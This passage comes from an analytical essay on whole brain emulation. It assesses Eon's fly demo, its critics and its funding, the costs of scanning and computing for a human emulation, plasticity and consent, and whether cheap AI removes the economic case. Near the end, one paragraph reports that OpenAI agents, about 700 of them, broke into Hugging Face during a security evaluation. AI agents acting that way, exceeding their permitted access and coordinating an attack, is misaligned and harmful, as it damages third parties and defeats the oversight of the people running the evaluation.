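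Wissner-Gross's announcement, in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives the 2024 model's accuracy as 95%. That figure is consistent with the paper's largest single test. Shiu and colleagues activated each of 106 types of neuron in the model's feeding region to see whether it made MN9, the neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's mouthparts, fire. They then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies and watched whether that segment moved.

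| | Real flies lifted the mouthparts | Real flies didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a response | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no response | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most of the types didn't trigger mouthpart lifting, so predicting "no response" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model's ten correct predictions of movement are much better evidence. It predicted movement for 11 types, and 11 types picked at random would include, on average, only one or two of the 14 that produced it.

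The wiring also matters. When the researchers stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run of the correct model, but in only one run out of 100 after they shuffled the connection strengths. This supports Andregg's view that the architecture of a brain holds a great deal of information. None of these tests involved walking, searching for food or choosing between activities, so they don't show that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time.

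#### What critics disputed

Critics objected to the word "upload" and to a video that seemed to show more than it did, but few objected to the engineering. The fullest critique, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* on the brain preservation blog Preserving Hope, points out that NeuroMechFly could already walk, groom and navigate before Eon added a connectome. If a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) replaced the brain model, the video would look much the same.

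This seems right, and it explains why the video should have little effect on a careful investor. A script could have produced the same film, so the film is about equally likely whether human emulation would succeed or fail. Eon could have shuffled the brain model's connections to check how much the model contributes, but the technical post reports no such test. Even a good result would show only that the wiring selects the right behaviour, since the controllers would still carry it out.

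Other scientists complained about the lack of detail. According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), which reports interviews by The Verge, the neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari thought the technical post was not enough to validate the claims. The Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates had expected a detailed account of the whole method. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the brain model's code was public but the code linking it to the body was not, although that link was the new part. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed definitions and success criteria, so that viral posts can't replace validation.

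Andregg answered the critics by saying that uploading comes in different levels. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard, the 2024 model was already a partial upload, as was any other model that uses a real wiring map. That would leave the word "upload" with very little meaning. Still, Eon's team had conceded most of the technical points. They wrote in their post that the simulated fly has hardly any internal state, such as hunger, and no learning, and that nobody should take it as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Andregg also acknowledged in his announcement that it can't form long-term memories, but far more people saw the headline than these caveats.

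#### What investment followed

Eon was trying to raise money when the video came out. On 9 March, the day after Andregg's announcement, Wissner-Gross gave an interview about it. TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), reports that Eon was raising funds to emulate a mouse brain and eventually a human brain, with the fly as its proof of concept. The summary appears to be machine-made and misspells the company's name, so it is a poor source for details, but its account fits Eon's stated plans.

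The only investment with a published figure is a $3.5 million seed round led by the technology company Protocol Labs. The figure comes from an undated announcement by another investor, Untapped Ventures, so it's unclear whether the round came before or after the video. Untapped Ventures mentions successful fly experiments but could easily mean the 2024 model, since it credits Shiu with "the first fruit fly brain upload". If the investors were already describing his earlier work that way, the video may have changed their views less than other people's.

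According to the same announcement, Eon aims to produce a complete mouse emulation within two years. Its seed round is 3.5% of $100 million, the lowest estimate for a comprehensive mouse programme. By early October 2026, seven months after the video, there seems to have been no public announcement of a larger round or of a result in mice. There is no visible surge of investment in Eon or in human emulation generally, though start-ups sometimes keep an investment quiet for months, so Eon may have raised money it hasn't announced.

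In its announcement, Untapped Ventures also says that the worm is the only organism with a complete connectome, although the fly brain's was finished in 2024. The firm says that a large collaboration has recently completed a map of the mouse brain, with about 75 million neurons, but the actual map covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. The firm may have checked more carefully in private than its announcement suggests. But an investor who can believe that the mouse brain has already been mapped might undervalue a real mouse connectome and be too impressed by a convincing animation of a mouse.

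Impressive fly videos have since become easy to make. When the Janelia research campus released its connectome of a male fly's nervous system, hobbyists connected versions of it to video games and a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the source code he could find and concluded that most of the demos don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title plays a rhythm game, but its maker trained it on a single track, and it barely uses what it sees. Some people also launched joke cryptocurrencies during the craze, so in a sense the demos attracted money, but not necessarily for neuroscience.

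### ChatGPT and spending on AI

People who expect a mouse emulation to attract large investment may have ChatGPT in mind. OpenAI released it as a free preview on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within two months. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft's combined capital spending, on data centres and much else, was roughly $150 billion in 2023 and over $200 billion in 2024, and has risen steeply since.

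Even in this case, investment began before the demonstration. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and newspapers reported talks about more money in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The four companies' total spending was about the same in 2022 and 2023, partly because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses. The big increase came more than a year after the release, once the companies could see what customers would pay for.

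The most important difference between ChatGPT and a mouse emulation is that ChatGPT was a product. Within about two months of its release, OpenAI was charging subscribers $20 a month, and software companies were paying to build on the same models. Investors could count users and revenue without deciding whether the system was truly intelligent. A mouse emulation might interest drug companies and research laboratories, but the general public would have no everyday use for it. Investors in human emulation would value it almost entirely for what it implied about a different product, many years away.

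The AI spending was also less risky than spending on brain emulation would be. If one AI product fails, its owner can rent the data centre to somebody else, but hundreds of microscopes built to image expanded brain tissue would have far fewer customers. Google and Microsoft also feared losing existing businesses, such as web search, to a rival with better AI, whereas no company currently has a business that it would lose to the first human emulation.

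OpenAI's own history offers a closer parallel. In 2020 it released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text and impressed researchers. GPT-3 was good evidence that making such models larger made them better, and it brought in some investment, but far less than the surge that followed ChatGPT, which made similar technology easy to use and popular. If this comparison is fair, a working mouse emulation would, like GPT-3, persuade experts and some adventurous investors, but very large investments would come only once there was something people wanted to buy. However, chips, models and competition all changed between 2020 and 2023, so the comparison can't show how much of the surge was due to having a product.

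### Did doubt hold the money back?

The Human Brain Project counts against the premise that doubt keeps large funders away, if that means doubt among neuroscientists. Their doubts were widespread and well founded in 2013, and the Commission funded the project anyway. The premise could reasonably be defended by saying that only funders' own doubts matter, and that the Commission believed Markram. But that makes a working mouse emulation less important. If a confident scientist with a model of a small piece of rat cortex could win a billion-euro competition, funders can be persuaded by much less than a working mouse. A good speaker, or a government that wants a flagship project, might be enough.

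Eon's case is consistent with the premise but gives it little support. The demonstration was weak evidence about human emulation, and little new money has visibly followed. Investors may be waiting for better proof, but they may also be waiting for a source of revenue, or simply prefer to invest in AI. Only a strong demonstration with no commercial use could distinguish between these explanations, and nobody in brain emulation has produced one yet.

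The participants in the Foresight Institute workshop thought that emulation would probably need a large research organisation with shared goals, while academia tends to sideline risky and ambitious work. A mouse emulation would remove neither problem, although a team able to build one might already be such an organisation. The workshop had only $6,000 to give away, in three grants that the participants awarded by vote. They already took emulation seriously, but the $10 million plan for a "lo-fi" mouse upload came sixth of eight, and a survey of scanning methods came first.

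Funding that follows a demonstration may also have had other causes. Companies release demonstrations when they want money, as Eon did, so the founders may have been negotiating a funding round for months before the video came out. Demonstrations and funding can have a common cause. President Obama announced the US BRAIN Initiative about two months after the Commission chose the Human Brain Project, and both probably owed something to general enthusiasm for brain research at the time. People remember ChatGPT partly because investment followed, and they don't cite as precedents the many impressive demonstrations that attracted no investment.

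Better evidence would come from funders who turned down human emulation, then changed their minds after seeing a particular result and could explain why. Anyone who wants to test whether a mouse emulation would trigger investment could start collecting evidence now by asking the people who control large research and investment budgets how likely they think human emulation is to work, what they would pay for it today, and what they would pay if a mouse emulation passed a test of the original mouse's memories. Some would surely misjudge their own reactions. But if most said their real objection was the lack of a customer, a working mouse emulation would be much less likely to trigger investment than supporters of the idea expect.

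## What would remain to be done after the mouse

The trigger claim assumes that most of the work left after a mouse emulation is scaling up, which can be done with more money. Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction can be used to test this assumption, because extra funding can quickly relieve a shortage of microscopes or computers but may not bring a discovery about neurons any sooner.

The distinction affects how much a funder can control when human emulation arrives. If only scanning capacity or computing held it back, a government or company could bring it about quickly by spending enough. If researchers still couldn't turn a scan into an accurate model, the same funder would have to wait no matter how many microscopes it bought.

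### Details a mouse could settle

A working mouse emulation would close some gaps in neuroscience. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed features of the nervous system that an emulation might have to include and informally estimated how likely each was to matter.

| Feature | Does an emulation need it? | Extra work if so |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling chemicals and ion channels still to be discovered | Very likely | Minor, once known |
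| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor, since the human cord has only about 13.5 million neurons |
| Chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium, with a model of how they spread |
| Growth of new neurons and reshaping of old ones | Somewhat likely | Medium, with a model of how cells grow |
| Glial cells | Possibly | Minor, though storage would rise at least tenfold |
| Electric fields that affect neighbouring neurons | Possibly | Medium, with a fine-grained electrical model |

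If an emulated mouse behaved and learned normally without glial cells, a human emulation could probably leave them out too. The spinal cord also learns some control of movement, and an emulation of the brain alone would lose that learning. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a standard cord might adapt to each new brain, but that the simulated body might be almost paralysed for what felt like months. A mouse team could test this by attaching one scanned cord to several emulated brains.

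A level 3 mouse, with realistic sleeping and waking activity, wouldn't settle these questions, because the model might still lack something that learning depends on. A level 4 mouse, with the full behaviour and learning of its species, would settle most of them. The exceptions concern slow processes, such as the growth of new neurons, which might matter only in an emulation that ran longer than the tests.

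### Scanning a human brain

Scanning is the part of the work that best supports the idea that only scale would remain. An informal 2026 estimate, made with an AI system's help, starts from 80 microscope-years to scan a mouse brain, or 20 electron microscopes working for four years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

The mouse figure is a projection, since nobody has mapped more than about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain at this level of detail, but it follows from the speed of current microscopes. At a spacing of 10 nanometres, a 500 mm³ brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ image points. A microscope that captured 200 million points a second without stopping would need 79 years. Zanichelli and colleagues are less optimistic and think it would take 40 to 50 microscopes to image a mouse brain in five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years.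 At that rate, a human brain would take between 480,000 and 600,000 microscope-years.

Even the lower estimate requires 38,000 microscopes, each working for five years. Each costs $0.5 million to $10 million, and maintenance might cost as much again, so the total would be between $38 billion and $760 billion. The informal estimate of around $100 billion is towards the low end of that range.

Expansion microscopy might be far cheaper, but the low cost estimates assume a combination of two methods that nobody has yet combined. At the speed LICONN has reached in mouse cortex, imaging a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years, more than electron microscopy would need. The ExA-SPIM microscope captures 946 million points a second, about 56 times LICONN's 17 million. If it could image tissue prepared for LICONN at the same level of detail, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.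 ExA-SPIM microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so the 16,000 needed to finish in a year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

So far, ExA-SPIM has resolved details about 250 nanometres across in the original tissue, while LICONN resolves about 20. A new lens and greater expansion should bring ExA-SPIM to between 50 and 150 nanometres, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider close to what mapping requires. The figure of 16,000 microscope-years is therefore an engineering target that has not yet been met.

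The estimate also covers only one pass over the tissue. Microscopes can distinguish perhaps four to six kinds of labelled molecule in each pass, so an emulation that needed data on 20 kinds would take four or five passes.

| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, informal estimate | 190,000 | Projected from current speeds |
| Electron microscopy, from Zanichelli and colleagues' mouse figure | 480,000 to 600,000 | Projected from current projects |
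| LICONN at its published speed | 890,000 | Shown on 0.001 mm³ |
| LICONN's detail at ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 | Not yet shown |
| The same, with 20 kinds of molecule | 64,000 to 80,000 | Not yet shown |

The participants in the dialogue about David Dalrymple's plan assumed a much slower microscope and arrived at about six million microscope-years, nearly 400 times the lowest figure here. The estimates vary widely, but each is for an amount of microscope time that a funder could buy, and finishing a mouse brain would show which is most accurate.

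SYNAPSE, an alliance of about ten X-ray facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, already plans to image a whole human brain. At its reported speed of a cubic millimetre a minute, this would take about 2.3 years of continuous imaging. But its images show details no smaller than 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to see synapses. Imaging at 20 nanometres would mean recording about 3,400 times as many points.

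#### Costs that grow along with the scan

Proofreading may cost more than the microscopes. With the fastest method so far, it would cost about $65 million for a mouse brain and about $180 billion for a human one. Even if a mouse connectome came in on budget, a human one could therefore remain unaffordable unless automatic tracing kept improving. It probably would, since better software needn't cost more for a larger brain, but a human connectome would depend on that research succeeding as well as on scaling up.

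Storage is expensive too. Zanichelli and colleagues expect images of a human brain to fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Even after the best compression they cite, which shrinks such images 128-fold, storing them for a year would cost roughly $4 billion to $5 billion at a cloud price of $20 a month per terabyte. Technicians would also have to prepare about 1.2 million blocks of tissue, each a cubic millimetre. At 1.5 to 2.5 hours a block, that is a year's work for 900 to 1,500 people. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the facilities required to modern semiconductor plants, which are large projects that investors do fund.

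More money can also improve computing, although the best simulations are still slow. The Fudan University model of 86 billion neurons ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. At that speed, simulating a week of learning would take at least 15 months. Memory and the connections between processors now limit such models more than calculating speed does, and engineers can improve both without new neuroscience.

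### Preserving and cutting the brain

The human brain's size also makes it harder to preserve for scanning. Technicians have to fix the tissue chemically before it decays, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn that emulation requires preserving much larger volumes of tissue, with far less damage, than ordinary brain research does. The time a fixative needs to soak into tissue grows roughly with the square of the distance. A human brain is about 13 times as wide as a mouse brain, so a fixative that reached the middle of a mouse brain in a day would need about six months to reach the middle of a human one.

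Technicians avoid this by pumping the fixative through the blood vessels. They can anaesthetise a healthy mouse and begin while its heart is still beating. The same procedure would kill a healthy person, and many people who die naturally have failing circulation in their last hours. In 2018, a team that included Robert McIntyre won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a whole pig brain with its synapses intact, which suggests that size alone isn't the main difficulty. Obtaining a human brain in good condition may depend more on medicine and law than on chemistry.

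Longer connections are also harder to trace across the cuts between slices. Suppose software matches an axon correctly across 99.9% of cuts. It would trace an axon that crosses ten cuts in a mouse brain without a mistake 99% of the time, but one that crosses 150 cuts in a human brain only 86% of the time. An error rate that was acceptable in the mouse would break about one in seven of these long human connections.

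A complete mouse scan (level 1b) would show that the method worked on a small brain preserved under ideal conditions. Even a level 5 mouse, a copy of one recognisable animal, wouldn't show that the method worked on a large brain preserved at the end of a long illness. Mistakes would also be harder to correct in a human emulation. If the mouse team discovered that it had failed to label an important molecule, it could scan another mouse of the same strain, but a team copying a particular person would have only one brain to scan.

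A level 5 mouse would settle one worry about preservation. Scanning loses the brain's ongoing activity, including anything held only in working memory. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to cause only amnesia for the last moments before the scan, because people have recovered after near-drowning in cold water stopped their brain activity. An emulated mouse that remembered a maze it learned a week before the scan would support that expectation.

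### Plasticity rules over days and years

After a working mouse emulation, the least complete part of the neuroscience might be the plasticity rules, which describe how brains change over time. These changes happen at several speeds. A synapse can weaken or strengthen for a fraction of a second after repeated use, while changes that store memories develop over minutes to hours. The small spines on which many synapses sit can appear or vanish within hours or days, and a neuron's branches grow and retract over months. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably leave out the growth of new neurons. A human emulation hired as an engineer, or bought as a way to survive death, would run for much longer and could not leave out slow changes in general.

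These rules are hard to learn because researchers can't watch everything that matters in the same synapse. Light microscopes can image the same spines repeatedly near the surface of a living mouse's brain, but they don't show most of the molecules that cause a spine to change. Electron and expansion microscopy show much more, but only at one moment, because the tissue has to be dead. Researchers would have to grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate each in a particular way, preserve them at different times and compare the results.

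A funder could buy as many of these experiments as it liked, but nobody knows how many are needed. The informal estimate puts the cost at about $5 million for 10,000 measurements, $100 million for a million and $5 billion to $10 billion for 100 million. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, so researchers who used the results from one batch to plan the next would have to wait again. More money therefore would not reliably close this gap in neuroscience, because the funder would be paying for measurements without knowing whether they will produce a rule that works.

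A level 3 mouse could have synapses that never change, so it would leave almost all questions about plasticity unanswered. So would a mouse that had passed only a test of old memories. A level 4 mouse would have to learn as real mice do, so its developers would have found rules for how synapses change that worked, at least for as long as they tested it.

How long the mouse emulation was tested could matter a great deal. Suppose its rules contain a small mistake that makes synapses 0.1% stronger each day than they should be. After a five-day maze task the error would be 0.5%, which nobody would notice. After two years, most of a mouse's life, the synapses would be about twice as strong as they should be, and after ten years about 38 times as strong. Running the emulation for a whole simulated lifetime would expose a mistake this large, but not one that took 20 years to cause trouble, and there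 would be no living mouse of that age for comparison.

#### Could one set of rules serve every brain?

People who expect an easier path from mouse to human can reply that researchers need to learn the plasticity rules only once. Individuals differ mainly in how their neurons are connected, and a scan captures that. Much the same molecular machinery changes the synapses in everybody's brain, so researchers could reuse the rules in every later emulation, adjusting them for known genetic differences.

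That argument concerns people, but it extends fairly well to other mammals. Mice and humans use many of the same receptors and enzymes to strengthen synapses, so a mouse project might pay for most of what a human project needed. If so, this would be one of the best arguments for the trigger claim, because the least predictable part of the research would be done before investors in human emulation came in, and they could spend their money on scanning.

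But small chemical changes can have large effects on a person. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, antidepressants can change how people respond emotionally, and a few nights without sleep make it much harder to learn. None of these effects requires different wiring. Rules that were nearly right for humans might therefore produce somebody who could talk and remember but learned badly or had a different temperament. The reply is probably correct about the general form of the rules, but it is less convincing about their exact settings.

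Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the mouse rules for how synapses change also hold in humans. Surgeons sometimes remove living brain tissue from patients, and researchers can keep slices of it alive long enough to stimulate the neurons and measure how they respond. They could use the mouse rules to predict how the human synapses will change, then check. If the predictions were accurate for several kinds of neuron, an investor would have good reason not to budget for working out the rules again in humans. Slices don't survive for months, so this would test only the faster changes.

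### Human cells and circuits

The human brain also differs from the mouse brain in its proportions, cell types and wiring. It has about 1,200 times as many neurons overall, but about 1,900 times as many in the cortex. In 2018, scientists described "rosehip" neurons in the human cortex, a type of inhibitory cell that nobody had found in mice. Loomba and colleagues (2022) found that inhibitory cells were about 2.5 times as common in samples of human cortex as in samples of mouse cortex, with many more connections to one another. Wildenberg and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than neurons in mouse cortex.

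Many of these differences matter less than they seem to, because a scan of a human brain would record its wiring directly, including how many synapses each neuron has. Differences in how the parts behave are the problem. If a human neuron responds differently from a mouse neuron of the same shape, software trained on mice will predict its behavior incorrectly, and the scan won't reveal the mistake.

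A level 1a parts list for the mouse could therefore not serve as one for humans, and no higher level of mouse success would change that. Researchers would have to measure the human parts separately, though a mouse success would show them which measurements to make. Tissue from surgery would help with the cortex, but it comes mostly from the few areas where surgeons operate, in people who are ill, and it provides very little information about healthy neurons in the brainstem.

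Emulating a monkey brain could be an intermediate step between mouse and human. A macaque brain has about 200 times the volume of a mouse brain and roughly a tenth or less the volume of a human brain, based on Zanichelli and colleagues' storage figures. Scanning one would take roughly 1,400 microscope-years at the most optimistic speed. Researchers can also record from monkeys' brains in ways they can't from people's. If investors wanted to see a monkey emulation before funding a human one, a working mouse emulation would lead to investment in monkey emulation first.

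### Checking a human emulation

Mouse modellers can record from the animal they plan to scan and use recordings from many others. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, put electrodes into 267 brain areas in 115 mice performing the same task. Nothing similar exists for people. In one surgical study, researchers recorded up to about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes, or roughly one in every 860 million neurons in the brain. Researchers also can't use light to silence chosen neurons in a living person, because they would first have to modify the cells genetically. They can use magnetic stimulation or implanted electrodes, but these affect large groups of neurons together.

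A level 4 or 5 mouse emulation would be strong evidence that a model can work without recordings of most cells, because its developers could have recorded at most a small fraction of that mouse's neurons. But it wouldn't show that a model can work without any recordings from comparable brains. If the mouse team had tuned every region against data from hundreds of other mice, the human team couldn't copy that method.

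Brain implants may eventually help researchers test a human emulation. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, and its first three users had spent more than 4,900 hours with it by 2025. Someone with such an implant could agree to years of recording and to a brain scan after death. Researchers could then compare the emulation's activity with the recordings, though only near the electrodes.

Humans also have a large advantage over mice as subjects because they can talk. A volunteer could write down 100 private memories before the scan and leave the list with a referee. The developers could then ask the emulation about those events without knowing the answers. The emulation could also tell them that its left hand felt strange or that it couldn't remember yesterday. A mouse team would have to guess at such problems from behaviour. Speech can't replace recordings when developers need to locate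 a fault, but it might be a better test of whether the whole emulation works.

### Memory and personality

A human emulation would have to meet a much higher standard than a mouse emulation. An emulated mouse that made nine out of ten turns correctly would pass the maze test, but few hospitals would employ an emulated surgeon who had lost a tenth of her training. Mouse memories are also at most a few years old, while a customer who wanted to survive death through emulation would expect to remember childhood.

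Only a level 5 mouse would provide evidence that scans preserve individual memories, and it might also provide some evidence about personality. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical mice differ consistently in how anxious, sociable and curious they are. Researchers could measure these traits before the scan and look for them in the emulation.

But that test might miss the errors that matter most to people. A mouse emulation impaired as if by a mild sedative could still find its food, and its keepers might still recognise it. A human emulation with the same impairment might be unable to do its job, and its family might say it wasn't the same person. A level 5 mouse would therefore show that memories can survive a scan, but not how accurately a human mind would survive one. The employer and the customer would each need evidence from above level 5, which could not come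 from a mouse.

### Consent and failed copies

Developers of a mouse emulation can run a faulty version, see what goes wrong, delete it and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. Some people would object on behalf of the mice, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought concern for animal welfare might in time extend to emulated animals. Each faulty version of a human emulation might be a person who is confused, frightened or in pain. Developers could find many faults only by running the emulation, and nobody knows how to tell from the outside whether it is such a person.

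A volunteer could consent to the scan, but the copy would wake up in circumstances the volunteer had never experienced and might want something different. If it asked its developers to stop, they would have to decide whether the volunteer's consent still applied. If it was too damaged to ask, someone would have to decide on its behalf whether to repair, pause or delete it. Pausing would leave the choice open, since developers could store a damaged copy and repair it years later, which no doctor can do with a patient. But someone would have to keep paying for the storage and caring about the copy.

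Mouse success at any of the five levels would not answer these questions, but it could reduce the number of failures. If 90% of mouse emulations worked and the rate were the same for people, 100 of the first 1,000 human volunteers would end up as damaged copies. A medical regulator would probably reject that success rate, even though a mouse laboratory might be delighted with it.

This also limits how much money can help. Engineers often solve hard problems by making many attempts quickly, and a rich investor can usually pay for more attempts. If the law treated each human emulation as a possible patient, developers would need approval for every attempt and a plan for each failure. They might manage only a few attempts a year, even if they had enough microscopes for many more.

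## Whether advanced AI would remove the reason to invest

In the earlier example, an investor received $1 trillion if human emulation succeeded. Most of that money would have to come from the work of emulated people, and by the time they could start working, AI might do the same work for less. In that case, a mouse emulation could convince everyone that human emulation was possible without giving them a reason to fund it.

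### The parity condition

At the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that, as a source of labour, emulation makes sense only if it costs no more in total than AI that does the same work. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he divided the cost of emulation into scanning, imaging and running, and compared the cost of imaging with that of training an AI system. The two are comparable because a developer pays for each once and can then make any number of copies of the emulation or AI system.

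Suppose developing the first emulation costs F, all its copies together work H hours, and each hour costs r to run. An hour of emulated work then costs F/H + r. AI has the same kind of cost, with training in place of scanning. If F is $50 billion and a million copies work without a break for ten years, development adds 57 cents to the cost of each hour. With 50 copies, it adds about $11,400. To compete, emulation therefore needs a very large number of copies that are each cheap to run.

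### What an emulation would cost to run

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Readers can follow the calculations in the appendices, but the memo's author describes these as less polished and mostly written by the AI model Claude, so the figures are rough.

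The calculation starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey that divides each of the brain's 86 billion neurons into five sections and updates 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. This takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. A brain model has to run on an H100 chip's slower circuits, which manage about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second, because the fastest ones are suited to language models. At that rate the model would need about 209,000 chips, and moving data in and out of memory would raise the number further.

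The memo then adds long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles the computing, and describes ways to reduce the total. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so more than 99.9% of the synapse updates change nothing. Software that updated a synapse only when a spike arrived might run the whole model 10 to 50 times faster. Storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again. Memory then becomes the limit. The synapses take up about 3.5 petabytes and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs roughly 40,000 chips. Simpler neuron models wouldn't help much, because the synapses would still need the space.

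To get down to 20,000 chips, the memo's central figure, developers would have to delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after this. The central price of $40,000 an hour depends on these deletions, even though some of those synapses may hold memories that a customer is paying to preserve.

Even that price is far above the alternatives. The table assumes that a 2,000-word memo takes a person three hours to write.

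| Who writes the memo | Cost |
|---|---|
| A professional at $200 an hour | $600 |
| An emulation at normal speed | $120,000 |
| An emulation at five times normal speed, on the same chips | $24,000 |
| A current AI model at $10 to $30 per million tokens (fragments of words) | 3 to 9 cents |

This comparison favors AI, because the person might write a better memo and a difficult task can use far more tokens. But using a thousand times as many tokens would still cost only $30 to $90.

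Chips are scarce as well as expensive. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, which could run 2,000 emulations if they were used for nothing else. The million emulated workers in the earlier example would need 500 times as many chips.

Cheaper chips could eventually cut an emulation's cost by the factor of 40 to 200 needed to match a professional's wage. But they would also make AI cheaper, probably by a similar factor, so emulation would gain little on its main competitor unless researchers found a way to run a brain with less computation. Large savings may be possible. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second might match the brain's abilities, which is about what one H100 can do on calculations that suit it. Developers might train a small neural network to imitate an emulation, but they might have to run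 the emulation for months or years to produce the training data. They would also have to show, as with the "lo-fi" mouse, that the network was still a copy of the person and not just a good imitation.

The parity condition looks very hard to meet. Hanson's economic case depends on emulations becoming cheap while AI is still worse than people at a large share of valuable work.

### Motives that cheap AI leaves in place

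People who hope to survive as emulations would still be customers, but most couldn't afford the running costs of about $350 million a year, or $40,000 an hour. They could have their brains scanned and wait for prices to fall. Once extracted from the images, the wiring and synapse data for one person might take up 2 petabytes, which would cost about $480,000 a year to store at the cloud price used earlier.

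AI could still reduce this demand. If it sped up medical research enough to extend ordinary lives, many customers would prefer a treatment to a procedure that destroys the brain.

Another reason to want emulations is their use in medicine and basic science. Asimov Press argues that an emulation would behave like a real nervous system, but scientists could alter it as freely as other software. A language model can summarise research on epilepsy, but it can't show how a seizure spreads through one particular brain.

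Much of this value would come from mouse emulations. If running costs scale with the number of neurons, a mouse emulation would need about 17 H100s and cost around $33 an hour. A laboratory could run 100 copies, silence a different group of neurons in each, and compare them for about $3,300 an hour. This might replace some experiments on living animals, though the ethics of virtual laboratory animals also came up at the Foresight Institute workshop. Drug tests would be harder, because many drugs act on the liver or on molecules that the emulation leaves out.

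A mouse emulation could therefore be a useful product even if cheap AI were widespread, but its buyers, like the health agency described earlier, might never need a human emulation.

### Emulated people as a safeguard against AI

For some donors, advanced AI is the main reason to fund emulation. They worry that there may be too little time to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses copying alignment researchers into software and running them faster. An emulated person should start with human values, and people have long experience of how human minds go wrong.

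The participants were more worried about a shortcut in which developers train an AI model to predict brain activity. Such a model could match all the recordings of a person's brain and still behave unpredictably in a new situation. With an emulation that reproduces the brain's structure, researchers could test whether its responses have the same causes as a real brain's. The safety case therefore requires this kind of emulation.

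The Foresight Institute says the plan is viable only if advanced AI doesn't arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort can bring emulation much sooner, and the effort doesn't create new dangers. Three years later, researchers still haven't emulated a mouse, and AI has advanced quickly.

According to the 2026 memo, emulated researchers probably wouldn't help even if they arrived in time, because by its estimate they could think only about five times as fast as people. A brain model has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, updating the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds per step. Running at ten times normal speed would allow only 10 microseconds per step, whereas five times allows 20, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate.

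Fifty emulated researchers running at five times normal speed would experience a combined 250 years in one calendar year, at a cost of about $17.5 billion. That might be worth paying if the researchers were exceptional and nobody else could do the work. However, the scan would have to capture their brains almost perfectly. According to the memo, a slightly inaccurate emulation could be "effectively drunk or insane". An impaired researcher might be a poor judge of whether an AI system is safe.

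The memo also questions whether emulations would be more trustworthy than AI, since developers can inspect an AI model's internal workings and spend years testing it. This objection looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Extensive testing hasn't made AI reliable yet. But emulated people would be under extraordinary pressure, in circumstances no human has experienced, and nobody has tested them.

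Donors could instead use emulations as a record of human values for AI developers to study. According to the memo, though, researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing. This seems right for most purposes. An emulation would also let researchers repeat a conversation from the same starting point, but one person's answers might not represent anyone else's.

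Neuroscience research toward brain emulation might help with AI safety before anyone finishes an emulation. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this research could lead to fast connections between brains and computers, which might help with alignment. A donor attracted by that possibility could fund brain implants directly, without waiting for a working mouse emulation.

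#### Would partial results speed up AI first?

The post on net harm described earlier gives AI safety donors a reason to oppose emulation research altogether. To emulate a whole brain, researchers would first have to learn how parts of it work, and AI companies could use those findings. A team could try to keep its results secret, but the project would probably need many people over many years, and staff would leave and take their knowledge with them.

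Machine learning makes the problem worse. Researchers who can't measure how some part of the brain learns might train an artificial substitute until the whole system performs well. It is easier to find a substitute that performs well than one that works the way the human brain does. The result might behave like a person for half a minute, then gradually become less human as it learned, while remaining very capable.

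Mapping a brain may be safer than modelling how it learns. A connectome of the cortex mostly shows what the animal has learned, and much less about how it learns. Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem could help with AI alignment if, as some researchers believe, those regions produce the drives behind human social behaviour. A donor who accepts this might pay for a mouse connectome but oppose a mouse emulation that learns.

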